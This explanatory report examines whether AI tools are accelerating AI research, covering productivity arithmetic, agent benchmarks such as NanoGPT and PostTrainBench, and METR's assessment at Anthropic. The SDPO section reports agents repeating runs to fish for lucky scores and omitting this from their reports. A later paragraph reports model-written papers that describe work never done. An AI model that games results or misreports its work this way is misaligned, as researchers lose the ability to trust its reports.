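For the engineer with the 40-hour week, the gain shrinks from one level to the next. AI makes her coding four times as fast, so 20 hours of coding take 5. Her other 20 hours of work don't change, so she finishes a normal week's work in 25 hours. That is an uplift of 40/25, or 1.6, if she fills the remaining time with an equally valuable mix of work. Even if coding took no time, the rest would still take 20 hours, so the uplift could not exceed 2. Three extra hours spent reviewing the AI's code would reduce the uplift from 1.6 to 1.4.

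Even if everyone at the laboratory worked 1.6 times as fast, its algorithms would improve by a smaller factor, because researchers also need compute for experiments, and AI tools haven't given them more chips. Greenblatt estimates that the speed of algorithmic progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With the same compute, progress would be 1.6^0.55, or about 1.3, times as fast.

Models also improve because companies train them with more compute, and faster researchers don't directly speed up the growth in compute. Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and one third to larger training runs. A 1.3-fold speed-up in algorithmic progress therefore speeds up overall progress by a factor of 2/3 × 1.3 + 1/3, or about 1.2.

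| What becomes faster | Calculation | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks | 20 hours / 5 hours | 4 |
| The engineer's whole job | 40 hours / 25 hours | 1.6 |
| Improvement of the laboratory's algorithms | 1.6^0.55 | 1.3 |
| The laboratory's overall AI progress | 2/3 × 1.3 + 1/3 | 1.2 |

A fourfold speed-up on coding tasks thus makes progress 20 percent faster. If the fourfold gain applied to the whole job, algorithms would improve about 2.15 times as fast, and overall progress would be about 1.75 times as fast. This difference is why Greenblatt wants Anthropic to explain what its staff meant by fourfold.

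The exponents are also guesses. Greenblatt considers a labour exponent between 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible, which would put the final figure in the example between 1.1 and 1.26. If experiments near the size of the largest training runs are essential, faster researchers might add less than any of these values imply.

Anthropic estimates that the reported fourfold uplift makes its overall progress less than twice as fast, because promising ideas need testing at large scale. It also followed up several early claims that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution on its own, and found that the contributions were real but smaller than people had first thought. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

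## Can AI agents make research advances on their own?

How much AI helps researchers depends on how much time people have to direct and check its work. AI agents are models that run programs, look at the results and decide what to do next. If they could do research alone, people's time would no longer limit how much they could do. Agents have already improved AI code and training methods without help, mostly on tasks where a program could score each attempt quickly and cheaply. But they have mostly failed in tests of open-ended research, where the researcher also has to decide what to try and whether a result means anything.

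### Tasks with a clear score

Google's AlphaEvolve (2025) uses the company's Gemini models to write many versions of a program, scores them automatically and builds new versions from the best ones. According to *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026), AlphaEvolve reportedly sped up a key kernel in Gemini's training by 23 percent and found a better way to schedule computing jobs, which recovered 0.7 percent of Google's computing power worldwide. A kernel is a small program that does one kind of calculation on a chip, so the whole training run speeds up by much less than 23 percent. If the kernel took up 5 percent of training time, for example, the run would finish about 1 percent sooner.

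In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy set an agent to work on code that trains a small language model. Each trial took about five minutes on one chip. Over two days, the agent tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, which together cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by about 11 percent. Karpathy had worked on the same code and missed these changes. He called them real but not "ground-breaking" research. Only about one trial in 35 succeeded, so the approach depends on trials that take little time and compute. If each trial had taken a day, running all 700 in sequence would have taken almost two years.

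Anthropic tracks its models with a similar task, in which the models must speed up a program that trains a small language model on ordinary processors. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the program 4 times as fast.

That is a large improvement in the models, but it doesn't mean Mythos Preview could make Anthropic's training 52 times as fast. If a person can quadruple a program's speed in a working day, the program still has room for many easy improvements. Cunningham and Shetty mention a 142-fold speed-up on another benchmark, which an agent got by replacing ordinary Python code with calls to a standard mathematical library. Code that skilled engineers have already optimised offers few gains of this kind.

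### The apple-picking model

Cunningham and Shetty compare an agent to a robot that picks apples alongside a person. The robot works faster for the same money but reaches only the lower branches. As a formula:

apples remaining = λ × e^(−r_H × x_H − r_A × x_A) + (1 − λ) × e^(−r_H × x_H)

λ is the share of possible improvements that agents can find. x_H is spending on people and x_A is spending on agents, while r_H and r_A are the rates at which each finds improvements. The first term covers the easier improvements, which both can find, and the second covers the harder ones, which only people can find.

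Suppose agents can reach 40 percent of the improvements and search ten times as fast as people for the same money, so that r_A is 1 and r_H is 0.1.

| Budget | Found by agents alone | Found by people alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 10% |
| 2 | 35% | 18% |
| 5 | 40% | 39% |
| 10 | 40% | 63% |

A test that stopped at a budget of 1 would make the agents look more than twice as good as people. At 10, people are well ahead, and spending more on agents would achieve nothing. A company that could use both would make more progress by switching to people before the two columns are equal. After it has spent about 1.8 on agents, they have found five sixths of what they can reach, and the next dollar buys more progress if it is spent on people.

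The model also implies that two agents are worth less than two people, because the second agent searches for the same easy improvements as the first. On what they call a loose reading of the evidence, Cunningham and Shetty value an agent's work in March 2026 at about a week of professional labour in one passage and about a month in another. On either figure, running the agent again would not produce the same gain.

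Most growth models assume that AI makes human researchers faster or adds AI researchers who are as good as people. Either change raises the rate of progress for as long as it lasts. In the apple-picking model, a new agent produces a one-off gain, and people then continue to make progress at the same percentage rate as before. A more capable agent can make harder advances, which produces another gain. If companies release new agents often enough, progress could still look smooth.

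The model leaves out people who work with AI and any shortage of compute for experiments. It also assumes that human discoveries don't create new work for agents, though they often might, since a new training method comes with new settings that an agent can tune.

### The cost of a one percent gain

In July, METR (2026) used the crossing point in this model to define a measure called the expenditure horizon. This is the budget at which an agent and human researchers achieve the same improvement. In the example above, it is about 5. With a smaller budget, the agent achieves more than the humans.

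METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of performance as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors set 82 records and cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, a 33-fold speed-up. Some of their ideas were also useful outside the contest. One was Muon, a new way of adjusting a model's parameters during training, which cut the time by 21 percent and has since been used to train models with up to a trillion parameters. Two records from AI systems cut the time by about 1.2 and 0.9 percent, using standard techniques such as combining two operations into one.

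To estimate the cost of human progress, METR interviewed two of the most active contributors about six of their records. Those records took about 140 hours of work and produced a total gain of 9.8 percent, or 14 hours for each percent. METR also had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the work behind every record, then raised those estimates by 58 percent to match what the contributors said. METR's final estimate was about 16 hours for each percent, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

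The contest probably took more labor than METR's total of about 1,650 hours. That total leaves out about 500 hours that one contributor alone had spent thinking and talking about ideas, as well as the work of outside researchers whose papers inspired some of the records. Each of the two contributors spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on compute across all their records. One of them said the bottleneck was ideas, not compute, though this may be true only of very small models.

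The cost of each percent improvement stayed about the same while training time fell from three minutes to one and a half. Taken literally, this means that research on NanoGPT was not getting harder, unlike research in the fields for which economists have estimated r. METR doubts that the pattern would hold over a wider range.

METR then gave six models up to $10,000 each, including the cost of chips for experiments, to improve on a record of 85.56 seconds from March 2026. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR ran their programs again. GPT-5.5 gained about 1 percent and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5 percent. People would have gained about 4 percent for the same $10,000, based on METR's estimate of what human improvements cost.

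This gives an expenditure horizon of $2,300 for GPT-5.5 and $3,300 for Opus 4.8. Both numbers depend heavily on the estimated cost of getting a 1 percent gain from human work. The horizon for Opus 4.8 rises to $14,400 if that cost is $10,000 instead of $2,500, and falls to $120 if it is $1,000. The size of the agents' gains doesn't depend on this estimate, and METR concludes that agents working alone have had little effect on progress in the contest.

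The set-up may have made the agents look worse than they are. They spent 70 to 90 percent of the money on experiments, and METR thinks many of these were wasteful. It expects that a better set-up would reduce the cost but probably not increase the largest gain. The March record also included some AI-generated improvements, so other agents had already found some of the easier ones.

However, some of the gains had little practical use. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes worth about 60 percent of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50 percent of GPT-5.5's. Some of the rejected changes, such as freezing part of the network just before the model reached the required score, worked only because the target was fixed. The maintainer admired GPT-5.5's improved method of loading data but described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs", which would be less useful for other models.

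More recent models can do better. Prime Intellect, an AI company, ran a related NanoGPT contest that counts training steps instead of seconds, and found that Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5 did much better than the other models it tried. None of them produced a fundamentally new method. In a similar image-recognition contest, described in the blog post *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 improved mostly by shortening the training schedule, whereas Fable added new ideas to an existing solution. Better agents may also help the people who use them. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Fable 5 users took about 4.4 hours to match what Opus 4.6 users achieved in eight.

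### Harder problems and open questions

Agents can do poorly even on tasks with a clear score. In a benchmark called PostTrainBench, an agent has ten hours and one H100 chip to turn a model that only predicts text into one that does well on tests of skills such as mathematics. According to *ImportAI 449* (2026), an issue of Jack Clark's newsletter Import AI, the best agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, scored 23.2 percent, while versions that the models' developers had trained to follow instructions scored 51.1 percent. The comparison favours the developers, who weren't limited to ten hours on one chip. An agent running on an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had scored 9.9 percent.

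*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder problem set by Epoch AI. The agents again had a clear score to improve, but they needed a new method to improve it. Their target was the gain from Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent technique that trains a model on its own earlier mistakes. Epoch AI chose SDPO because the paper introducing it was not in the training data of the two models tested, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each model had 3,000 GPU-hours for experiments and no internet access.

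Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Sol's method achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. After Owen and Bye corrected for the slowdown and left out gains from other sources, the figure was 15 percent. Even that improvement seems to have come from copying older methods.

Both agents also repeated nearly identical training runs, which gave them more chances to get a high score by luck. Their working notes show that they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 wrote that the repeats were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only briefly in its final report. Sol left them out of its report. Anyone who used these agents for research would have to check every result, which would take up some of the time the agents saved.

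Two later models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, and Epoch AI gave Fable 5 the full text in a separate test. All three still scored below the original method, so the agents had trouble carrying out a good idea as well as finding one. Epoch AI has so far tested only this one technique, and the result might be different for another.

When research has no ready-made score, researchers also have to decide what would count as an answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) took the main questions from two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 six days to write its own paper on each question, with $3,000 of model credits and additional GPU credits. The submitted papers weren't public, so the agent couldn't look up the findings. The original authors,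 who had spent months on the same questions, reviewed the agent's papers and rejected both.

AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes what went wrong, based on more than a hundred hours that the researchers spent reading the agents' logs. The agents proposed some directions that the reviewers found impressive, but quickly dropped them after trying them on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims on the first day and never fundamentally changed course. The agents also consulted AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

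Both agents stopped with hours left and more than half of their model credits unspent, so a larger budget would probably not have helped. The team repeated the test with a different model, which R&D World identifies as GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, and saw the same failures. Two papers are still a small sample. The reviewers also knew they were reading an AI's work, and they may have preferred their own approach.

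More recent models have similar problems in other sciences. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University gave nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, 15 open problems in fields such as plasma physics and materials science. According to Inc. Russia, none of the 135 resulting papers met all the requirements, and 114 failed a check for scientific honesty, most often because the model described work it had not done. GPT-6 Astra judged all the papers, including its own, and human scientists agreed with its quality ratings only about two thirds of the time. The exact counts are therefore uncertain, especially since superficial novelty can mislead AI judges (*ResearchGym*, 2026).

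### An alignment problem that agents solved

Agents have done much better on a research problem for which Anthropic defined a score. The problem is how a strong model can learn from a weaker one without copying its mistakes. This matters for alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. A score of 0 means the strong model ends up no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers.

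Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.97 in five days, according to a summary of the work, *AI Agents Beat Humans on Weak-to-Strong Research*. Human researchers had scored 0.23 after seven days. The agents worked a total of 800 hours, at a cost of $18,000. They chose their own experiments, shared findings on a forum and could submit each method for automatic scoring.

This is more than tuning a few settings, and it is hard to reconcile with the view that agents can only finish what people have nearly solved. But people had chosen the problem and the measure of success, and the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' test struggled badly with those parts of research. The experiment also used small models, with about 0.5 billion parameters for the teacher and 4 billion for the student, so the method may not work for the largest models.

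### What the laboratories report

AI companies can observe agents doing everyday research, which outside tests can't reproduce. In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads", meaning Claude does the work under human supervision. The share rose from less than 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. Anthropic used its own models for the ratings, so the result depends on how well Claude can judge its own work. The index also doesn't measure the value of the work, so if Claude leads the easiest quarter of the research, the effect on progress could be small.

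In the same month, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The claim rests on OpenAI's own measurements. Even among successful tasks of four to eight hours, more than half needed human intervention.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often agents succeed at tasks without help. From March to October, the success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. According to Infobae, OpenAI warns that part of the rise may reflect changes in which tasks researchers give the agents. If researchers learned which tasks suit the agents, the success rate would have risen even without better models.

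OpenAI also asked its researchers where the main ideas behind its recent models came from. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, pretraining researchers credited people with all the main ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some pretraining researchers said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with every idea they named for both models.

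Outsiders cannot check most of these figures. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that evidence about the automation of AI research comes almost entirely from what companies choose to release. For comparison, Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its own work in November 2026. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six, including the two in the title, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

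### Does cheap checking matter more than task length?

How long a task takes a person, the measure METR's time horizon uses, does not by itself explain these results. Agents succeeded at Anthropic's alignment problem in five days but failed to write an acceptable paper in six. A weaker model can't explain the difference either, because the agents that failed ran on Opus 4.8 and those that succeeded ran on the older Opus 4.6.

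Ease of checking fits the evidence better. A NanoGPT run takes under two minutes on eight chips, so METR could repeat a run more than 40 times using only about eight GPU-hours. That many repeats expose a gain that came from luck. In Epoch AI's test, the agents could present lucky results as progress until somebody read their logs. Checking the answers to the two NeurIPS questions required experts who had already spent months on the subject. When results are easy to check, an agent can be wrong hundreds of times and still make progress, as Karpathy's did.

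OpenAI's figures support only part of this explanation. In October, success rates differed by 11 percentage points between the two groups of task lengths and by as much as 54 between kinds of work, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models. So the kind of work seems to matter more than length, at least between two and eight hours. But agents do badly at writing the code that runs finished models even though programs can test much of it automatically. The success rate for communication tasks, which rarely have an automatic score, was 69 percent, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. These tasks may be easier, or people may judge them less strictly.

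Tasks that are easy to check also tend to suit agents in other ways. They often reward small changes to known methods, while open-ended research usually needs a new idea. NanoGPT is among the easiest tasks to check, yet the agents in METR's study gained at most 1.5 percent on it, mainly by tuning settings. Fast feedback probably helps an agent find improvements it is already capable of finding, but doesn't make it capable of much more.

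None of these studies varied how easily agents could check their work while keeping the task the same. METR could do this with NanoGPT by giving agents the same budget but limiting how often they may score a program. If the agents' gains then fell sharply, success on small models would be a poor guide to research on the largest ones, where METR notes that testing a new algorithm can take millions of dollars of training compute.

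## Has AI progress sped up, and is AI the cause?

If AI tools speed up AI research, the newest models should be improving faster than earlier ones did. Public test scores show an acceleration, but the clearest one began in 2024, when AI could not yet do much of the research. The case for a second acceleration, caused mainly by AI, comes from one company, Anthropic, which has kept most of the evidence secret.

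### The acceleration of 2024

The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) grew about 90 percent faster after April 2024 than in the two years before, according to Epoch AI. Growth in METR's time horizon also sped up, by 40 percent from October 2024, enough to shorten a doubling time of seven months to five.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared how well different curves predicted later results. A better fit to past data doesn't prove that progress sped up, because a line with a bend in it always fits at least as well as a straight one. The paper used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of several mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning code.

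They tried eight curves, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. For the ECI, they first fitted each curve to the scores of models released up to June 2024 and measured its error in predicting scores over the next six months. They then added the next model and repeated the process. They also checked whether leaving out any single model would change which curve did best.

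On three of the four measures, the straight line did worse than curves that allow for acceleration. A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others, described the data best. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as the others.

A pair of straight lines describes progress that is steady except for one change of pace, while an exponential curve or a hyperbola describes progress that keeps getting faster. Several of these curves predicted individual measures about as well as the pair of lines did, so the test is good evidence that progress sped up but provides little evidence about whether it is still speeding up.

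WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not focused their recent training on these conditions. The other three measures consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers and developers can easily use reinforcement learning. Epoch AI warns that other skills may not have sped up as much. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed an acceleration.

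AI assistance probably did not cause the 2024 acceleration. By Anthropic's count, Claude wrote only a few percent of the company's code before February 2025, and in METR's trial, early-2025 tools slowed experienced developers down. The causes Epoch AI names are more likely: more reinforcement learning, more computation at the time of answering, and models that reason step by step. All three arrived within a few months of one another. Progress on the ECI therefore nearly doubled in speed while people still did almost all the research, so a later doubling could also have causes other than AI.

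### Time horizons depend on the tasks

METR's doubling times have become shorter too, but part of the change comes from the tasks. In January, METR (2026) replaced its set of tasks with a larger one, and the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89 for the same models. The trend became steeper because the new tasks shortened the horizons of two versions of the older GPT-4 by 35 and 57 percent and lengthened that of the newer GPT-5 by 55 percent. The change of tasks alone raised the measured growth rate by 22 percent (109/89).

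Other choices in the analysis matter less for the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human completion times, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the reanalysis. The horizons were much less certain. For example, counting people's failed attempts made the horizons 28 to 47 percent longer. The reanalysis could not test whether METR used more skilled people for the harder tasks. If METR did, the hard tasks would look shorter than they are, and the horizons of the newest models would be too low.

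In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) updated METR's measurements with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that require judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

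### Why a faster trend does not identify its cause

Suppose a laboratory's score rose by 14 points a year and then by 21. In the months around the change, the laboratory doubled its research staff, bought more chips for experiments, adopted a new training method and gave everyone AI agents. Any of these could explain the extra 7 points a year, and the scores show only their combined effect.

A trend can also speed up when none of its parts does. Benjamin Todd gives an example in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* He calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised eightfold rate in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so the total grows faster as Anthropic becomes a larger part of it. If one company starts with revenue of 10 and grows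 3.5-fold a year, and another starts with 1 and grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third.

The history of best scores has a similar problem, because different companies hold the top score at different times. Studying a single company avoids this, and its internal records may also show what else changed.

### METR's investigation inside Anthropic

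METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is the most detailed attempt so far to measure how much a company's AI progress has sped up and find out why. METR staff worked on it at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They did the work of about two and a half full-time employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), and took no payment from Anthropic except free use of its models.

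Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models and data on training compute, algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers and spending on AI agents. METR also saw internal surveys and interviewed about 15 employees. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

Access to unreleased models matters because a company can use a model in its research for months before releasing it, or never release it. METR's data included three recent unreleased models, which it calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training them between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. For an unreleased model, METR used the date when most employees could start using it.

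The main measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

After combining this with its other evidence, METR was more cautious. Most of the team think Anthropic is now improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not be surprised if the multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3. The team still disagrees about this. It had thought a marked acceleration unlikely because research gets harder and progress depends on growing compute, so a company would need a remarkable increase in something else to speed up that much.

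METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It is less sure that no major bottleneck will stop progress in the next 12 months, because its view of possible bottlenecks changed several times as it got new information.

### How reliable is the factor of 1.9?

The confidence interval covers only one kind of error, the uncertainty in each model's score. It doesn't cover the choice of models or the way the index turns test results into points. To see why the conversion matters, consider the formula that Epoch AI used for its mathematics index. The probability that a model answers a question correctly is:

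p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (θ − b)))

θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If a is 1 and b is 0, a rise in ability from 0 to 1 increases the success rate from 50 to 73 percent. A rise from 3 to 4 increases it only from 95 to 98 percent. When models answer almost everything correctly, a few extra right answers can therefore mean a large gain in ability, and the size of that gain depends on how difficult the index assumes the remaining questions to be.

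This is a problem for AECI because Anthropic's models are close to the maximum score on more and more of its benchmarks. METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks, and most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well, according to Brinsa. An estimate of 1.1 would mean there was hardly any acceleration.

The ratio also depends on the baseline. If Anthropic progressed unusually slowly before October 2025, a return to its normal pace would look like an acceleration. If its normal pace was 20 percent higher than the one METR measured, the ratio falls from 1.9 to about 1.6. Bot Mutiny reports that METR gets only 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. METR suggests this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

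OpenAI's figures also suggest a smaller change. Its internal version of the ECI has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report. Epoch AI's own index has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's rate is 17 percent higher, but the two rates come from different versions of the index and overlapping periods. OpenAI's researchers also use AI agents heavily, so if agents had doubled the pace at Anthropic, one might expect a larger effect at OpenAI.

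The data might also show a jump followed by a smaller acceleration. Anthropic's Mythos models are larger than its Opus models, and a larger model can raise the score once without lastingly changing the pace of research. As thezvi acknowledges in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, one could argue from the public models alone that progress jumped when Mythos arrived and otherwise continued as before. The scores of the unreleased models make that argument much harder to defend.

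dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, had Claude Opus 5.5 redraw METR's graph under several assumptions. A jump at Mythos fits the data quite well if the later slope is also 1.63 times the earlier one. If the faster slope starts ten weeks after the first Mythos model, to give researchers time to make use of it, the figure is 1.69. These graphs contain very few models with large errors, so they can't show which version is right. They do suggest that a jump would explain only part of the 1.9.

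METR also warns that AECI consists mainly of tasks with easily checked answers. If developers aim their training at such tasks, scores can rise faster than the models' usefulness for research. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that this has already happened. The length of the real research tasks that OpenAI's agents can complete 80 percent of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. But researchers may give agents harder tasks as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress in Naam's comparison. The comparison also includes little or no data from Anthropic, which has not published comparable records.

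The error could also go the other way. METR saw signs that some growth rates have risen again recently, and evidence that AECI has sometimes understated growth in what models can do in practice.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

METR estimates that about 80 percent of the current acceleration is due to AI, though it bases this figure on judgement and calls it very uncertain. Anthropic's staff disagree about the share.

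The 80 percent applies only to the increase in pace. If Anthropic progresses 1.9 times as fast as before, the increase is 0.9 times the old rate. 80 percent of 0.9 is 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. The table repeats the calculation for other values.

| Total speed-up | If AI caused 50% of the increase | If AI caused 80% | If AI caused all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
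| 1.4 (all developers) | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 1.9 (main estimate) | 1.45 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| 2.8 (top of the confidence interval) | 1.9 | 2.4 | 2.8 |

The answer depends about as much on the total speed-up as on AI's share of it. If the estimate for all developers is right, AI's effect would be only 1.4 even if AI caused the whole increase.

Without the extra help from AI, Anthropic would have only the remaining 20 percent of the increase and would progress at 1.18 times the old rate. Its actual pace is 1.6 times that. This is another way to state the main estimate of 1.7, which measures AI's effect relative to the old rate instead of the present rate without the extra help. Neither figure includes whatever help AI was already giving before October 2025.

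We can compare the second figure with estimates of individual productivity. In Ryan Greenblatt's rough model of a laboratory, everyone would have to work about 3.3 times as fast across their whole job to make overall progress 1.6 times as fast. Thomas Kwa's central estimate for Anthropic's researchers in the second quarter of 2026 was 2.5 times, which in Greenblatt's model would make overall progress only about 1.4 times as fast. Newer internal AI models may have closed the gap, and Greenblatt's model relies on guesses. Still, METR's attribution requires a larger productivity gain than the most careful outside estimate found a few months earlier.

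Anthropic's employees report a much larger uplift. In informal Slack polls, they said on average that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats the result as very weak evidence because the employees voted with emoji reactions and probably didn't think about it for long. In Greenblatt's model, a 12-fold uplift would make overall progress almost three times as fast, which is at the upper end of METR's range. Either the staff overestimate the effect or something else, such as compute, limits progress more than the model assumes.

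OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and reports that the median answer was 40 percent of their team's headcount. If a team with agents and 60 percent of its people is as good as a full team without agents, the agents multiply each person's work by about 1.7. In Greenblatt's model, that makes overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast. OpenAI's researchers may get less from their agents than Anthropic's do, and they might answer differently if they really had to lose colleagues. But the question makes people compare agents with something whose value they know, and their answer implies a figure much lower than 12.

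The interviews show how AI could speed up progress. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that they now try far more of them. This is good evidence that AI changed the work, but not that the extra experiments produced better models. Others pointed to causes besides AI. Of the 11 researchers METR quotes, two mentioned hiring, and one of them thought it was probably the biggest factor, as dprkay notes. Another preferred an explanation that Anthropic has redacted, disclosing only that it is not AI.

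These causes remain possible even if training compute is ruled out, because a company can hire more researchers and give them more chips for experiments while its training runs grow at the same rate as before. METR had data on staff numbers, but outsiders can't see how METR used that data.

The timing is also hard to explain. METR thinks that factors other than AI played a large part in the acceleration in late 2025, but that AI now accounts for most of it. If the pace rose to 1.9 times the old rate in October 2025 and then stayed there, the other factors must have faded as AI's contribution grew. This could happen if, for example, a new training method produced large gains at first and smaller ones later. Alternatively, the pace may have risen in stages. dprkay thinks it was about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and reached 2 only recently. A rise in stages would be stronger evidence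 that AI is the cause, because it would follow the arrival of better AI tools. It would also imply that the acceleration was continuing in October, but this explanation depends on the scores of a few unreleased models.

### What Anthropic says about its own acceleration

Anthropic has published several lower figures, partly because it was measuring different things. Its August 2026 Risk Report described a significant speed-up from AI, but one of less than twofold. According to Brinsa, the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though it also considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private version's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

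The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, also reported no sustained doubling attributable to AI. According to thezvi, the card's estimate was a speed-up of at least 1.5. Under the card's wording, a doubling of the pace counts only if it lasts and AI caused it. A company could progress 2.2 times as fast as before and still not qualify if a fifth of the increase came from hiring.

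The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 put the increase in AECI growth from all causes at about 1.7. This is not comparable with the 1.7 in the table, which is for AI alone. METR's 1.9 is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released, as Infobae explains.

METR's central figures are therefore compatible with Anthropic's statement that AI has not doubled the company's pace. If AI caused 80 percent of the increase, the total speed-up would have to reach a factor of 2.25 before AI's contribution alone amounted to a doubling. But 2.25 is well inside METR's confidence interval, so the data can't rule out that Anthropic has already passed this point.

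The distinction matters in practice because Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of its research. From her reading of METR's findings and the policy, Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is more cautious. It agrees with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic's previous risk report for overlooking that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

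### What outsiders can check

METR wrote an assessment of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from it, and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, which an outsider would need to check the 80 percent figure. METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal.

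Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of the company's safety work, gave two reasons for the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that the details are commercially sensitive, and that publishing what drives the acceleration could give other developers "a roadmap" for moving faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. The safety argument is reasonable for a description of a new training method, but weaker for figures such as the growth in research staff, which would help outsiders weigh the rival explanations without showing anyone how to train a better model.

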